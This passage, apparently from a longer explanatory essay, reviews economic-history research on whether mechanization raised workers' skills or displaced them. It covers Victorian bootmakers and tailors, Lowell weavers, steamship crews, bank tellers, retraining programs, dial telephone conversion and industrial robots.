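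## When did mechanization raise or change workers' skills instead of displacing them?

Hand spinners and hired farmhands lost work to machines and mostly got little in return. On the usual account, though, machines made weavers, factory hands and bank tellers more valuable and led to upskilling. Upskilling means that a worker's job changes to require more skill, or the worker moves to a job that does, usually for more pay. Deskilling is the reverse and lets less skilled, usually lower-paid workers do the job, as the shearing frame did in the Yorkshire cloth trade.

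People use "upskilling" for at least three events. Suppose an insurance office employs ten filing clerks at $30,000 a year. It buys a new records system, and a few years later ten analysts do the work for $45,000 each. The clerks may have learned the system and become the analysts. The office may have dismissed the clerks and hired ten graduates. Or it may have closed its records room and bought the service from a company in another city that employs the ten analysts. The number of jobs and the rise in average pay are the same in all three cases, but the clerks are better off only in the first.

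Most of the historical evidence is averages for an occupation or an industry, which can't show whether individual clerks learned the new work or lost their jobs to graduates. Finding out requires following individual people over time, which few researchers have managed to do.

### English bootmakers

The economic historian Hillary Vipond has studied how mechanization changed bootmaking in England. In 1851 about 220,000 people there made boots and shoes, roughly one worker in thirty, according to the newsletter Platypus Economics. Many were craftsmen who could make a whole boot, from cutting the leather to finishing the sole. In the late 1850s manufacturers began to use sewing machines on boot leather, and workers with the machines could produce more than four times as much as those without them. Once stitching was faster, the other steps held up production, so firms looked for ways to speed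 those up too.

Ordinary census tables don't show most of this change. Victorian census officials asked people to describe their occupations and received hundreds of thousands of different answers, so clerks sorted people into about 800 industries. Researchers have mostly used those categories since. In these tables, a man who made whole boots by hand and a man who riveted soles in a factory both count as bootmakers.

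Vipond (2022), in *Granular Occupational Data in 19th Century Britain*, went back to the original phrases, which an earlier project had digitized, and used a program to pick out the part of each phrase that names a task. "Boot and shoe binder" becomes "binder", and a master shoemaker who listed his four men, four women and five apprentices becomes a "maker". The tasks it identifies cover at least 95 percent of the people in each industry and yield about 15,000 categories of work instead of 800.

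The method depends on how people described their own work. Someone who wrote only "shoemaker" might have worked in a village shop or a factory. If factory workers gradually began naming their particular task, some existing jobs would look new. But the number of binders, who sewed the upper part of the boot by hand, fell just as sewing machines arrived and "sewing machinists" appeared in the census. A change in how people described their work would be unlikely to match the arrival of the machines so well.

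In the doctoral thesis *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain*, Vipond (2024) counted 152,000 craft jobs lost and 144,000 new jobs created in one industry between 1851 and 1911. The new jobs included machinists, riveters and operators, as well as foremen, clerks and managers. The industry employed about 213,000 people in 1911, barely changed from 1851.

Employment in bootmaking stayed level over those sixty years while England's population roughly doubled, so the industry's share of workers fell from about one in thirty to something like one in sixty. Platypus Economics explains the stable total by cheaper boots, but population growth must have helped a lot. Suppose output per worker rose fourfold across the whole industry. Sales then had to rise fourfold to keep employment level, and twice as many customers would have doubled sales even at the old price. On these rough assumptions,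 lower prices and higher incomes doubled the number of boots sold per person, and employment would have halved without the population growth.

Vipond also used linked census data to follow individual bootmakers. Those already in the trade, particularly men, rarely lost their jobs. The craft shrank because young men stopped joining it.

A trade can shrink this much without many dismissals. In a craft of 1,000 people, spread evenly by age, who each work for fifty years, twenty retire every year and twenty young people normally replace them. If only six join each year, the craft will have 300 members after fifty years, a loss of 70 percent, even though nobody had to leave early. English bootmaking lost about the same proportion of the jobs in its old crafts.

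As research on the bootmakers has progressed, its conclusions have become much more optimistic about incumbents and more pessimistic about entrants, although the job counts have hardly changed. Preliminary results in *Technological Unemployment in Victorian Britain* (Vipond 2020) suggested that about 30,000 women had experienced technological unemployment and that machines and reorganization had displaced 110,000 men. In 2023 Schneider and Vipond reported that about 150,000 jobs had disappeared and 142,000 had appeared, and that incumbents had not moved from the old jobs into the new ones. According to the thesis, most of the old bootmakers had carried on making boots in the old way, though a reader could easily have concluded from these results that they were out of work.

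The thesis describes young men as choosing not to enter the trade. A fall in entry could mean that some found better work, but it could also mean that some wanted an apprenticeship and no master would offer them one.

Moving to the new jobs was also difficult. Every English county lost craft jobs, but the new ones were concentrated in Leicestershire and Northamptonshire, which gained nearly half of them, according to Platypus Economics. A shoemaker's son in Devon would have had to leave home to enter the factory trade. In Devon itself, bootmaking declined much as it would have without the new jobs.

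Women who bound boots by hand probably fared worse than the men. Organized workers kept the sewing machine out of England in 1855, but manufacturers were using it by 1858, and the number of binders then fell steeply. In Vipond's preliminary results, nearly every county lost 90 percent of its binders. Most of the new sewing machinists were also women, but they worked mostly in the two boot-making counties, while binders had lived all over England. A married binder could hardly move there unless her husband could find work as well. National figures for women's work would obscure this difference in location and make the change look like one job simply replacing another.

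Men's craft work faced no single machine of this kind. Vipond thinks the cordwainers, who made whole shoes, probably lost out to the growing division of labor rather than to any particular invention. This took longer, so older men had time to retire. The evidence on individual women is also weaker, because historians link people between censuses partly by surname and most women changed theirs when they married. The reassuring result about incumbents is therefore mainly about men.

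The new jobs required new skills, but not necessarily more skill. A riveter who performed one operation all day knew less about boots than a cordwainer did, while a factory manager needed abilities that a village shoemaker did not. Bootmaking most resembles the insurance office whose analysts work in another city, except that most of the cordwainers kept their jobs until they retired.

According to Vipond, existing craftsmen suffered little because the machines were adopted slowly. Customers kept buying some handmade boots, and the existing craftsmen were enough to supply them. If a machine had taken over the whole trade in five years, the same number of craft jobs would have remained in the end, but most of the people who lost their jobs would have been in mid-career.

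English tailoring shows that a machine can also be used for years without changing an occupation much. Tailors began using sewing machines in the 1860s, mostly to make bespoke clothes a little faster. Kastis and Vipond (2024), in *Organizational Practices and Technology Adoption*, applied the same job-title method to tailors and found that fewer than 1 percent of native tailors were sewing machinists in 1881, but more than 10 percent were by 1911. Between those years, Jewish tailors fleeing the Russian Empire brought a different way of working, in which each person did one step in making ready-to-wear clothes.

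Kastis and Vipond compared districts that received many immigrants with districts that received few to test whether the immigrants caused the change. They predicted where later immigrants would settle from where Russian tailors had lived in 1851, before the machines arrived. In districts where more immigrants settled, more native tailors became machinists or specialists in a single task, fewer worked for themselves, and native firms grew by an average of 16 percent.

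Kastis and Vipond calculate that for every two general tailors displaced, one became a specialist and another a machinist. But they divided all tailors into these three groups, so when one group's share falls, the combined share of the other two must rise by the same amount. The calculation describes how the trade changed, but it is weak evidence that individual tailors learned to use a machine.

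### Weavers in Lowell

The best-known example of mechanization raising workers' skills is the cotton industry of Lowell, Massachusetts, which Bessen has studied. Over the nineteenth century, the amount of coarse cloth an American weaver could make in an hour rose about fiftyfold. Even so, the number of weavers quadrupled between 1830 and 1900 because people bought so much more cloth.

A power loom moved the shuttle and packed the threads together by itself, which made much of a hand weaver's skill useless. The weaver's job was now to keep the looms running. She replaced empty bobbins, watched for broken threads, tied them and restarted the loom. Later improvements automated some of these tasks, and mills gave each weaver more looms to look after.

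Automating most of the work in weaving made the remaining skill far more valuable, because experience matters more when a weaver has more looms. Suppose each loom runs for ten minutes before it needs attention, and that a beginner takes two minutes to fix it while an experienced weaver takes one. With a single loom, the experienced weaver makes only about 9 percent more cloth, because both weavers spend most of their time watching. A beginner can look after six looms before some stand idle waiting for her, while an experienced weaver can look after eleven. If each has as many looms as she can handle, the experienced weaver makes twice as much cloth.

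These figures are invented, but Bessen found the same pattern in the records of individual weavers. The weavers learned a great deal on the job, and as machines took over some tasks, skill at the remaining tasks brought a larger return. Schneider and Vipond cite this research as evidence that automating tasks was associated with higher skill.

The mills also changed whom they hired. In 1842 Lowell firms began giving weavers three looms instead of two. Before then, most weavers were young women from New England farms, who could read but usually left after a short time. Afterwards the firms hired more local residents, including Irish immigrants who could not read. Bessen found that literate women learned the work faster but local women stayed longer, which mattered more once the work took longer to master.

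Lowell weavers became more skilled, but mostly as new recruits learning a factory job. We can learn little from the evidence about people who had previously woven by hand. British hand-loom weavers, whose earnings collapsed in the same period, did not benefit from the need for experienced women to run several power looms each.

Even the Lowell weavers' wages barely grew for the first few decades, and the large gains came in the second half of the nineteenth century. Bessen's explanation is that machines and methods varied among early mills, so a weaver's experience was worth much less to another employer. She could not easily get a raise by threatening to leave. As technology became more standard and the number of experienced weavers living near the mills grew, employers had to compete for them, but most weavers of the 1830s had left the mills long before then.

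### From sail to steam

Upskilling and deskilling happened at the same time in merchant shipping. Steamships made up 12 percent of the world's merchant tonnage in 1860, 46 percent in 1890 and 76 percent in 1910. On long voyages, the coal for early engines took up too much cargo space, so steam became the better choice for crossing oceans only in the mid-1880s.

Chin, Juhn and Thompson (2005), in *Technical Change and the Demand for Skills during the Second Industrial Revolution*, studied how the shift from sail to steam affected ships' crews. They took each crew member's rank and wage from contracts signed before international voyages, and matched the contracts to registers describing the ships. Their data cover about 20,000 crew records from 564 voyages under sail and 111 under steam between 1891 and 1912, all on ships registered in Atlantic Canada.

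| | Sailing ships | Steamships |
|---|---|---|
| Average crew | 32 | 35 |
| Able-bodied seamen, share of crew | 70% | 24% |
| Able-bodied seamen, share of wages | 60% | 18% |
| Engineers | none | 4 |
| Engine-room operatives | none | 12 |

An able-bodied seaman had spent several years learning to find and handle a ship's many ropes. A typical sailing ship carried about 22 of these men, and a typical steamship about 8. Sailmakers nearly disappeared. Steamships instead hired a few engineers and a larger number of men to carry and shovel coal. The engineers had served apprenticeships or attended technical college, and had passed exams.

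Chin and colleagues explain the change with a model that Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz developed for factories. Production has two stages. First, skilled workers H turn raw capital K, such as an engine or a set of sails, into working machinery K*:

K* = min(aH, bK).

Here a is the amount of working machinery that one skilled worker can maintain, and b is the amount that each unit of capital can provide. The formula takes the smaller of the two quantities, so an engine is useless without an engineer and an extra engineer is useless without an engine. In the second stage, unskilled workers L use the machinery to produce the output Q, which in this case is a safe and timely voyage:

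Q = A × L^α × (K*)^(1−α).

Steam raised ships' general productivity, because one engineer could keep a large engine going, while sails had required many seamen. It also made production depend more on unskilled labor, because boilers needed constant shoveling. If that dependence increases enough, skilled workers become a smaller share of the crew, even though the ship can't sail without them.

Average pay was more than 40 percent higher on steamships, but this is not clear evidence of upskilling, because coal shovelers earned more than able-bodied seamen despite being less skilled. Chin and colleagues attribute the shovelers' higher pay to conditions in the engine room, which was so dark, badly ventilated and hot that employers had to pay extra to get anyone to work there. They cite a report that 100 coal carriers and stokers in the British merchant fleet killed themselves in 1893 and 1894.

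Able-bodied seamen, carpenters and mates all earned more on steamships than men of the same rank on sailing ships, apparently in part because they were more skilled. Steamship owners may therefore have picked the better seamen, much as the insurance office filled its jobs with more qualified people. The new skilled job, engineer, required entirely different training, and experience in handling sails did not prepare a seaman for it. Crew contracts don't record what happened to the seamen whom no steamship hired.

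### Steam in France and electricity in America

Evidence from French industry is more favorable to steam. France took national industrial censuses in the 1840s, when steam power was just starting to spread, and again in the 1860s. In several versions of one study, Leonardo Ridolfi, Carla Salvo and Jacob Weisdorf have used these censuses to compare industries that adopted steam with those that did not.

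*The impact of mechanisation on wages and employment*, an early version of the paper, reports that industries which already had many workers and high wages were more likely to go on to adopt steam. This suggests that owners bought engines to save on labor. It also means that simply comparing adopters with other industries would be misleading. The researchers therefore compared how the two groups changed over time, and found that the adopters ended up with more workers and better pay than the others.

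In the newest version, *Labour-Friendly Steam Power* (2026), Ridolfi, Salvo and Weisdorf try to rule out the possibility that growing industries simply bought more engines. They use differences in how well steam suited each industry and in how much it cost to replace water power with steam in each place. Neither should depend on how well a particular business was already doing. They again find that steam created jobs and raised wages.

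This research makes it hard to argue that steam always reduced employment in the industries that used it. But an industry that adopts steam can grow partly by taking customers and workers from one that doesn't. Comparing employment growth in the two would then overstate the country's gain in jobs, because the difference includes both the jobs the first industry added and the jobs the second lost.

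Higher pay in French steam-powered industries does not necessarily mean more skilled work either, as the coal shovelers at sea show. Franck and Galor also studied the spread of steam engines across nineteenth-century France in *Flowers of evil?* and concluded that early industrial technology relied on unskilled labor. They argue that this held back education, gave firms less reason to adopt skill-intensive technology later, and left industrial areas less prosperous in the long run. The two findings are compatible because a mill could hire more people and pay them better than a farm did, while giving them little reason to keep their children in school.

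The relationship between machines and skill seems to have changed in the early twentieth century. Schneider and Vipond summarize a 1998 paper by Goldin and Katz, who accept that earlier factories may have replaced skilled workers but found that in American manufacturing from 1909 to 1929 new technology went with higher pay. Factories were moving to machine processing in large batches or a continuous flow, and electric motors were taking over hauling and carrying, much of which unskilled men had done. Factories still needed skilled people to install and maintain the machinery, so skilled workers became a larger share of the workforce.

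Goldin and Katz found that industries with more capital per worker and more purchased electricity tended to pay production workers more, and that similar industries in 1940 employed better-educated ones. High schools were expanding rapidly in these decades, so employers could choose from many more educated young people. Middle-aged laborers, meanwhile, were unlikely to go back to high school when their factory installed new machinery. It is therefore more likely that employers hired new workers with more skills than that laborers learned new trades.

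### Bank tellers

In a 2015 article, David Autor reported that the number of American bank tellers grew from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, while banks were installing hundreds of thousands of automated teller machines. Optimists liked this example because the machines did what most people thought tellers were for.

Optimists could point to changes in tellers' work as well as to the extra branches that banks opened once each branch needed fewer tellers. Tellers spent less time counting cash and more time helping customers and selling loans and credit cards. The job seemed to have become more skilled without anyone needing to leave it.

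Both points were partly right at the time. But American states and the federal government also relaxed restrictions on where banks could open branches, so banks would probably have opened many new ones even without the machines. The American labor force grew by more than 40 percent between 1980 and 2010, while teller jobs grew by 10 percent, so tellers were already a shrinking share of workers. Although their work had become more varied, the typical teller in 2022 still earned roughly a fifth less than the typical American worker.

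By 2022, after the move to mobile banking, there were only about 360,000 tellers. Growth in the number of branches had previously made up for having fewer tellers in each one, but now both numbers were falling.

Whether automation appears to have reduced the number of bank tellers depends on the end date. There were more tellers in 2010 than in 1980, after thirty years of automation, but by 2022 there were over a quarter fewer than in 1980. Optimists can fairly object that phones caused the later losses and that the cash machine did not destroy the occupation. That distinction is less useful to someone deciding in 2010 whether to make a career as a teller, because workers are exposed to every later technology as well as the first.

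Hand-loom weavers also had about twenty good years before the power loom. The bootmakers' record looks better because it ends in 1911. Employment that year was nearly as high as in 1851, but the British footwear industry later lost most of its jobs, largely because of imports.

### Can retraining make it happen?

Governments often respond to automation by trying to retrain displaced workers for the new jobs. Schneider and Vipond note that researchers in MIT's program on the future of work focused their policy proposals on adult education and training, while admitting that this approach had seen relatively little success. Employers, including Amazon, also run training schemes, but researchers know more about public programs.

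The results of better evaluations are mixed. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan followed displaced workers in Washington State who took community college courses in the early 1990s. They reported in 2005 that the equivalent of a full year of courses raised long-term earnings by about 9 percent for men and 13 percent for women. For technical, mathematics and science courses, the gains were about 14 percent for men and 29 percent for women, while other courses had very little effect. These are respectable returns to a year of study, but displaced workers with long service often lose a larger share of their pay, and many complete much less than a year of courses.

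Trade Adjustment Assistance, the largest American program for a specific group of displaced workers, offered training and extended unemployment benefits to people who had lost jobs because of foreign trade. An official evaluation in 2012 found that, over four years, participants earned less than similar workers outside the program. Some of this gap was unavoidable, because people in a classroom aren't earning a wage. The comparison may also have been unfair, since people with worse prospects had more reason to enroll.

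In a 2018 study, Benjamin Hyman compared laid-off workers who sought benefits and training. Government investigators decided which groups of workers qualified, and some were more lenient than others, so whether a worker got help depended partly on who handled the case. Workers who qualified because of a lenient investigator earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years than comparable workers who did not qualify, though their yearly advantage had largely disappeared by the end of that period. The estimate covers the combined effect of the benefits and training.

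Some programs that train people for particular local industries have done better. In 2022, Katz and colleagues reviewed randomized trials of these programs and found earnings gains of 12 to 34 percent. But the programs screened applicants and mainly served low-wage workers, many of them young. It isn't clear they would work as well for a 55-year-old machinist, who would start again at the bottom of another trade with only ten years left to benefit.

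Retraining can help, but it has rarely restored what long-serving workers lose. It also does nothing for people affected by a machine before they have a job. Using the example of the bootmakers, Vipond argues that when machines are adopted slowly, governments should focus less on retraining existing workers and more on creating opportunities for the young people who would once have joined the trade.

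## What happened to telephone operators and factory workers when switches and robots arrived?

American telephone companies replaced their operators one city at a time, so researchers can compare cities that had automated with similar cities that had not. Industrial robots spread much faster in some industries than in others, so researchers can also compare areas with different mixes of industries, though this comparison is rougher.

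### Dial telephones, city by city

In 1920 AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and about half of its workers were telephone operators. Callers told an operator the number they wanted, and she connected the lines by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Nearly all operators were white women born in the United States, and most were young. AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940. Operators earned about as much as typists. Up to 40 percent of operators left each year, so many women passed through the job, including roughly one in seven white women born in the United States around 1900.

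Dial telephones let callers connect local calls themselves. Each turn of the dial sent electrical pulses to the exchange, where they moved a series of switches to complete the circuit to the other telephone. Telephone companies usually spent two or three years preparing an exchange for dial service, but the changeover took only a few minutes.

In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used AT&T records and more than 26,000 newspaper pages to determine when cities switched to dial. They concentrated on some 2,800 cities with at most 100,000 people, which usually switched all at once. By 1940, 261 of these had done so. The timing was partly accidental. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939.

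Larger cities tended to convert first, though, and they might also have had more openings for young women in other work. Feigenbaum and Gross therefore compared cities of similar size that had and had not converted, and checked that young women's employment had followed similar trends in both groups before the changeovers. Their results also held when they accounted for the job growth expected from each city's mix of industries.

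The number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent as soon as a city changed to dial service. That eliminated nearly 2 percent of the jobs that young, white, American-born women held there. Companies still needed operators for long-distance calls, information and emergencies, but they preferred experienced women for this more complex work.

National totals give a very different impression. The census figures that Feigenbaum and Gross report imply the following numbers of operators in the telephone industry:

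| Year | All operators | White American-born women aged 16–25 | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 73,000 | 52,000 | 21,000 |
| 1920 | 135,000 | 92,000 | 42,000 |
| 1930 | 182,000 | 108,000 | 74,000 |
| 1940 | 153,000 | 42,000 | 110,000 |

More telephone operators were working in 1940 than in 1920, even though dial service had reached 60 percent of AT&T's telephones by then. Most of the growth came before 1930, as people made more calls. But the number of young women working as operators fell by about 60 percent in the 1930s, while the number of other operators rose by almost half. Operators grew older as a group, much as English bootmakers had, because employers stopped hiring young people.

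### The next generation of young women

Young women who grew up after a city's changeover were about as likely to have a job as those who grew up before it. The lost operator jobs were equal to 0.66 percent of the city's white American-born women aged 16 to 25, including those without jobs, but the share with any job rose by an estimated 0.03 percentage points.

This estimate has a margin of error of more than 0.8 points either way, so by the usual statistical standard the data can't quite rule out that none of the lost jobs were replaced. The growth of particular occupations is better evidence that lost jobs were replaced. Among young women with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 points after a changeover, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share working as typists and secretaries by 0.5 points. Women in their early twenties often moved into office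 work that paid about the same, but teenagers more often ended up waiting tables, which paid less.

Cheaper telephone service can't explain why these other jobs appeared. Companies often raised their rates after a changeover, citing the cost of the new equipment, and Feigenbaum and Gross calculate that dialing saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone each year. For customers, the dial was close to so-so automation, like the self-checkout till, so it should have been bad for employment.

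Feigenbaum and Gross think reinstatement made up the difference. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not previously employed secretaries in that city. A doctor who wanted a stenographer, for example, may have been unable to find one while the telephone company was hiring so many young women. An earlier version of the study, *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross 2020), also reported that classified advertisements for these occupations increased after changeovers. None of this evidence directly shows an employer creating a job because operators had become available, but it is hard to see why secretarial work would otherwise have spread to new industries just after the changeovers.

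The evidence on wages is the weakest. The census first collected wage data in 1940, so there is no record of what workers in the same cities earned before the cities converted. Feigenbaum and Gross found no clear fall in young women's wages, but they can't rule out a fall of 10 percent.

The recovery also depended on local conditions. In the cities that suffered most in the first years of the Depression, young women's employment did fall after a changeover. In manufacturing cities, where most employers wanted men, new demand for young women's work seems not to have made up for the lost jobs. Displaced farm workers also did worse where factories were far away or had stopped hiring. Young white women could apply for a much wider range of jobs than Black women, and office work was booming. The share of women working outside farming who had white-collar jobs rose from about 20 percent in 1900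 to nearly half by 1950.

### The women at the switchboards

To find out what happened to existing operators, Feigenbaum and Gross had to follow women from one census to the next, even if they had married and changed their names. They used FamilySearch, a website where people build family trees and attach old records to their ancestors. An operator's descendants have often already found her in the 1930 census under her married name. With these links, Feigenbaum and Gross traced about 27,000 operators over ten years. They compared each one, where possible, with working women of similar age and background from the same neighborhood.

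Operators whose city changed to dial were about 8 percentage points less likely to be telephone operators ten years later. Many would have left anyway, to marry or have children, so the changeover cut the share who stayed in the job by roughly a third. The effect was largest for women over 25, who were 12 to 14 points less likely to still be operators and about 7 points less likely to be working at all. The effect on employment was smaller and less certain for younger operators.

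Operators who were still working ten years later were about 10 percentage points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation than if their city had kept its switchboards. On average, their occupations paid about 5 percent less. That figure is based on the typical pay for each occupation in 1940, so it does not include pay cuts for women who stayed in the same occupation.

A 1933 report by the US Women's Bureau covered 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later, 18 were back with a telephone company, 33 worked elsewhere, in shops, offices, factories and restaurants, and the remaining 27 were in neither group. Many of those who had found work had been unemployed first and now earned less.

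High turnover must have limited the damage, though women who had expected to stay had the most to lose. If 40 percent of operators leave each year and the company replaces none of them, only 36 percent remain after two years, a big enough reduction for many changeovers. But exchanges had to keep their switchboards fully staffed until the last night. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021), a companion paper on AT&T, describes how exchanges used a transitional workforce in the final months, in jobs that would end with the changeover.

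### Why the last switchboard closed in 1978

Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented mechanical switching in 1889. AT&T installed its first dial telephones thirty years later, in Norfolk, Virginia, and had 32 percent of its telephones on dial by 1930. In 1940, a witness at congressional hearings on technological unemployment warned that the whole system would be mechanized "in a few years". AT&T didn't finish until June 1978, when it converted Santa Catalina Island, off California.

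Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the first delay partly to how much else depended on operators. Besides connecting calls, operators timed them, wrote the tickets used for billing and helped callers who were lost. To replace them, AT&T had to rewire exchanges, distribute new telephones and directories, find another way to record calls, and teach the public to dial. Telephone numbers also had to change, because callers in large cities asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits, but a dial had only numbers. AT&T printed letters beside the numbers so that people could dial the first three letters of the exchange's name.

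Even when automatic switches worked, they saved little in a small town. A network with N subscribers has N(N − 1)/2 possible connections, which is about half a million for 1,000 subscribers and more than a billion for 45,000. Feigenbaum and Gross assume in their model that the cost of serving a network by hand rises with the number of possible connections. Under that assumption, a machine that cuts the cost per connection by a fixed amount saves about a hundred times as much in a network ten times as large. Most subscribers never call each other, so the formula surely exaggerates how fast costs rose, but calls in big cities did pass through more operators and larger switchboards.

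Larger cities tended to convert first, which fits this explanation. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least some dial service, compared with 31 percent of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7 percent of the rest. A scarcity of young women in a city had no detectable effect on when it converted, although AT&T's managers complained of a shortage of suitable operators. Owners adopted the power loom and the tomato harvester, by contrast, largely because hand workers had become expensive or hard to find.

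Publicly run telephone systems automated no faster than AT&T, whose status as a regulated monopoly might have slowed it. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, while Australia took from 1912 to 1991. The slow national pace gave an individual operator limited protection, because her local switchboard still closed overnight. She could benefit from the remaining switchboards only by moving to another town, as some older operators did.

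### Industrial robots in American towns

The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled machine that can be reprogrammed and has several purposes. A mechanical arm that welds car bodies counts as a robot because it could also paint them with different software and tools. Looms and elevators don't count because each can do only one thing. Between 1993 and 2007, American employers added about one robot per thousand workers. Car makers used more robots than any other industry.

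No one recorded which towns had the robots, so Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, estimated each area's exposure from the industries it had before most robots arrived:

exposure of an area = sum over industries of (industry's share of the area's jobs × rise in robots per thousand workers in that industry).

If car makers add 20 robots per thousand workers and other industries add none, an area with a tenth of its jobs in car making has an exposure of 2 robots per thousand workers, while one with a hundredth has an exposure of 0.2. Acemoglu and Restrepo measured the rise in robots using figures from European countries that were ahead of the United States in adopting them. American firms might buy robots because of a problem in their own industry, such as bad labor relations, that also affects jobs. European purchases are more likely to reflect improvements in the robots themselves.

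They then compared changes in employment and wages from 1990 to 2007 across 722 commuting zones, which are areas where people both live and work. They estimate that one more robot per thousand workers had these effects:

| | Share of population employed | Wages | Jobs lost per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the area, relative to areas with no exposure | −0.39 percentage points | −0.77% | about 6 |
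| In the United States as a whole | −0.2 percentage points | −0.42% | about 3.3 |

The figure of six jobs lost per robot is high because it includes jobs in shops, construction and personal services, which employ fewer people when factory workers have less to spend. The national effect is smaller because people elsewhere benefit from cheaper goods and from the profits that robots produce.

The national figures are much less certain than the local ones. Comparing areas can show whether exposed areas did worse than others, but it cannot detect a change that affected all areas equally, so Acemoglu and Restrepo had to use a model of trade between areas to estimate the national effects from the local ones. Their 2017 working paper gave a range of 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points for employment and 0.25 to 0.5 percent for wages, so the published national estimates are not a large revision.

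Even taken at face value, the national estimate implies far less than mass unemployment. One robot per thousand workers meant roughly 120,000 robots, and at 3.3 jobs lost per robot, about 400,000 lost jobs. American employment grew by about 25 million over the same fourteen years. But the losses were concentrated in a few places. Exposure rose by five to ten robots per thousand workers in some parts of Texas and the industrial Midwest, and by well under one in much of the country.

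The main statistical worry is that robots were concentrated in a few industries, so anything else that hurt car-making towns after 1990 could be mistaken for an effect of robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo found similar results when they excluded the car industry and when they excluded the most exposed 1 percent of areas, which included Detroit. The more exposed areas had also not been doing worse than others between 1970 and 1990. These are good checks, but the robot data cover only 19 industries, and areas with similar industries are not independent evidence. Rodrigo Adão, Michal Kolesár and Eduardo Morales showed in 2019 that, because of this lack of independence, studies with this design often understate their margins of error.

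Later American data suggest that robots did less harm. The Century Foundation reports that robots per thousand workers rose from 0.75 in 2009 to 1.81 in 2017. If each additional robot per thousand workers lowered the employed share of the population by 0.2 percentage points, that increase would have lowered it by about a fifth of a point, too little to notice during the recovery from the financial crisis. Jong Hyun Chung and Yong Suk Lee studied local areas from 2005 to 2016 and found that the effect of robots was negative at first but turned positive in later years. The estimate for 1990 to 2007 may therefore not apply to robots that firms install today.

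### Robots in other countries

German industry used about 7.6 robots per thousand workers in 2014, compared with 1.6 in the United States, so a loss of three to six jobs per robot would have been obvious in Germany. Wolfgang Dauth, Sebastian Findeisen, Jens Suedekum and Nicole Woessner applied a similar measure of robot exposure to German areas from 1994 to 2014 and found no effect on total employment. Each robot eliminated about two manufacturing jobs, but growth in services, especially business services, offset the loss.

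Dauth and his co-authors also used social security records to follow individual workers. Manufacturing workers who were more exposed to robots were no more likely than others to lose their jobs. They tended to stay with the same employer, and many moved to a different occupation in the same plant. The fall in manufacturing jobs came entirely from factories hiring fewer young people. This is probably the clearest modern example of automation hurting new workers rather than existing ones.

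Some workers in the Netherlands and Denmark fared worse than those in Germany when their firms adopted robots. Acemoglu, Hans Koster and Ceren Ozgen followed Dutch workers from 2009 to 2020. Blue-collar workers whose tasks robots could do earned less and were less likely to be employed after their firm bought robots, while their colleagues in other jobs gained. Anders Humlum found that Danish firms laid off production workers and hired technical staff when they adopted robots, and that older production workers bore most of the losses. Germany's strong works councils, which give employees a say over dismissals, may help explain why its existing workers did better. The German figures also average over all workers in exposed industries, so gains among engineers can mask losses among welders in the same industry.

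Comparisons across countries give more optimistic results. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels studied industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007 and estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth and lowered the prices of the goods produced. They found no significant fall in total hours worked, although low-skilled workers' share of employment fell. In Japan, where factories used robots on a large scale by the 1980s, Daisuke Adachi, Daiji Kawaguchi and Yukiko Saito found that when robots became cheaper, industries and areas that could use them employed more people.

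The evidence from China is much more negative. China installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots each year, so its experience matters most. Osea Giuntella, Yi Lu and Tianyi Wang used a survey that returns to the same Chinese households every few years. They found that a large but not unusual increase in local exposure to robots (one standard deviation) reduced employment by about 7.5 percent and hourly earnings by about 9 percent. People who kept their jobs worked longer hours. Less educated workers lost the most, some older workers retired early, and more people took technical training. The study, published in 2025, covers the early years of China's robot boom, when many factories were replacing large numbers of people who did simple manual work. Chinese factories have automated much further since then.

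Although these results differ too widely to average comfortably, Dario Guarascio, Alessandro Piccirillo and Jelena Reljic averaged 644 estimates of robots' effect on employment from 33 studies. They found signs that journals and researchers had favored results showing job losses, and after they corrected for this, the average effect was close to zero. This is good evidence against the idea that factory robots reduce employment everywhere they are used, but robots could still have caused serious losses in particular places, such as Detroit or a Chinese factory city.

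### Why firms with robots grow while jobs disappear

Researchers disagree partly because they compare different things. Studies of individual firms usually find that firms that buy robots take on more workers. Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka, for example, found that Spanish manufacturers employed about 10 percent more people after adopting robots. Business groups often cite such results as proof that robots create jobs.

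Suppose ten firms each employ 100 people and make 100 bicycles a week. One buys robots and now needs only six workers for every ten bicycles. It cuts its price and doubles its sales to 200, so it employs 120 people. Cheaper bicycles raise total sales only from 1,000 to 1,040, so the other nine firms sell 840 and employ 840 people instead of 900. The firm with robots has grown by 20 percent and its rivals have shrunk by about 7 percent. A study that compares them would find that robots have a large benefit for employment, although the industry now employs 960 people instead of 1,000.

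This is roughly what happened in France. Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo studied more than 55,000 French manufacturers, of which 598 bought robots between 2010 and 2015. The firms that bought robots expanded, but their competitors shrank, and employment in the industry as a whole fell. The Spanish study also found substantial job losses at firms without robots. A worker may therefore be safer in a factory that buys robots than in a competing factory that doesn't.

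Firms that buy robots also tend to be doing well already. Koch and his co-authors found that the more productive Spanish firms were more likely to adopt them. Some of these firms would have grown without robots, so simply comparing them with firms that didn't adopt robots overstates the robots' effect on growth.

Studies of areas or industries capture more of the job losses at rival firms, but they miss those at rivals abroad. If a German car maker uses robots to win customers from a French one, German employment can hold steady while French employment falls. German and Japanese manufacturers export heavily, which may partly explain why robots look less harmful to jobs there than in the United States. In that case, not every country could expect the German result if all of them automated at once.

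### Incumbents and entrants

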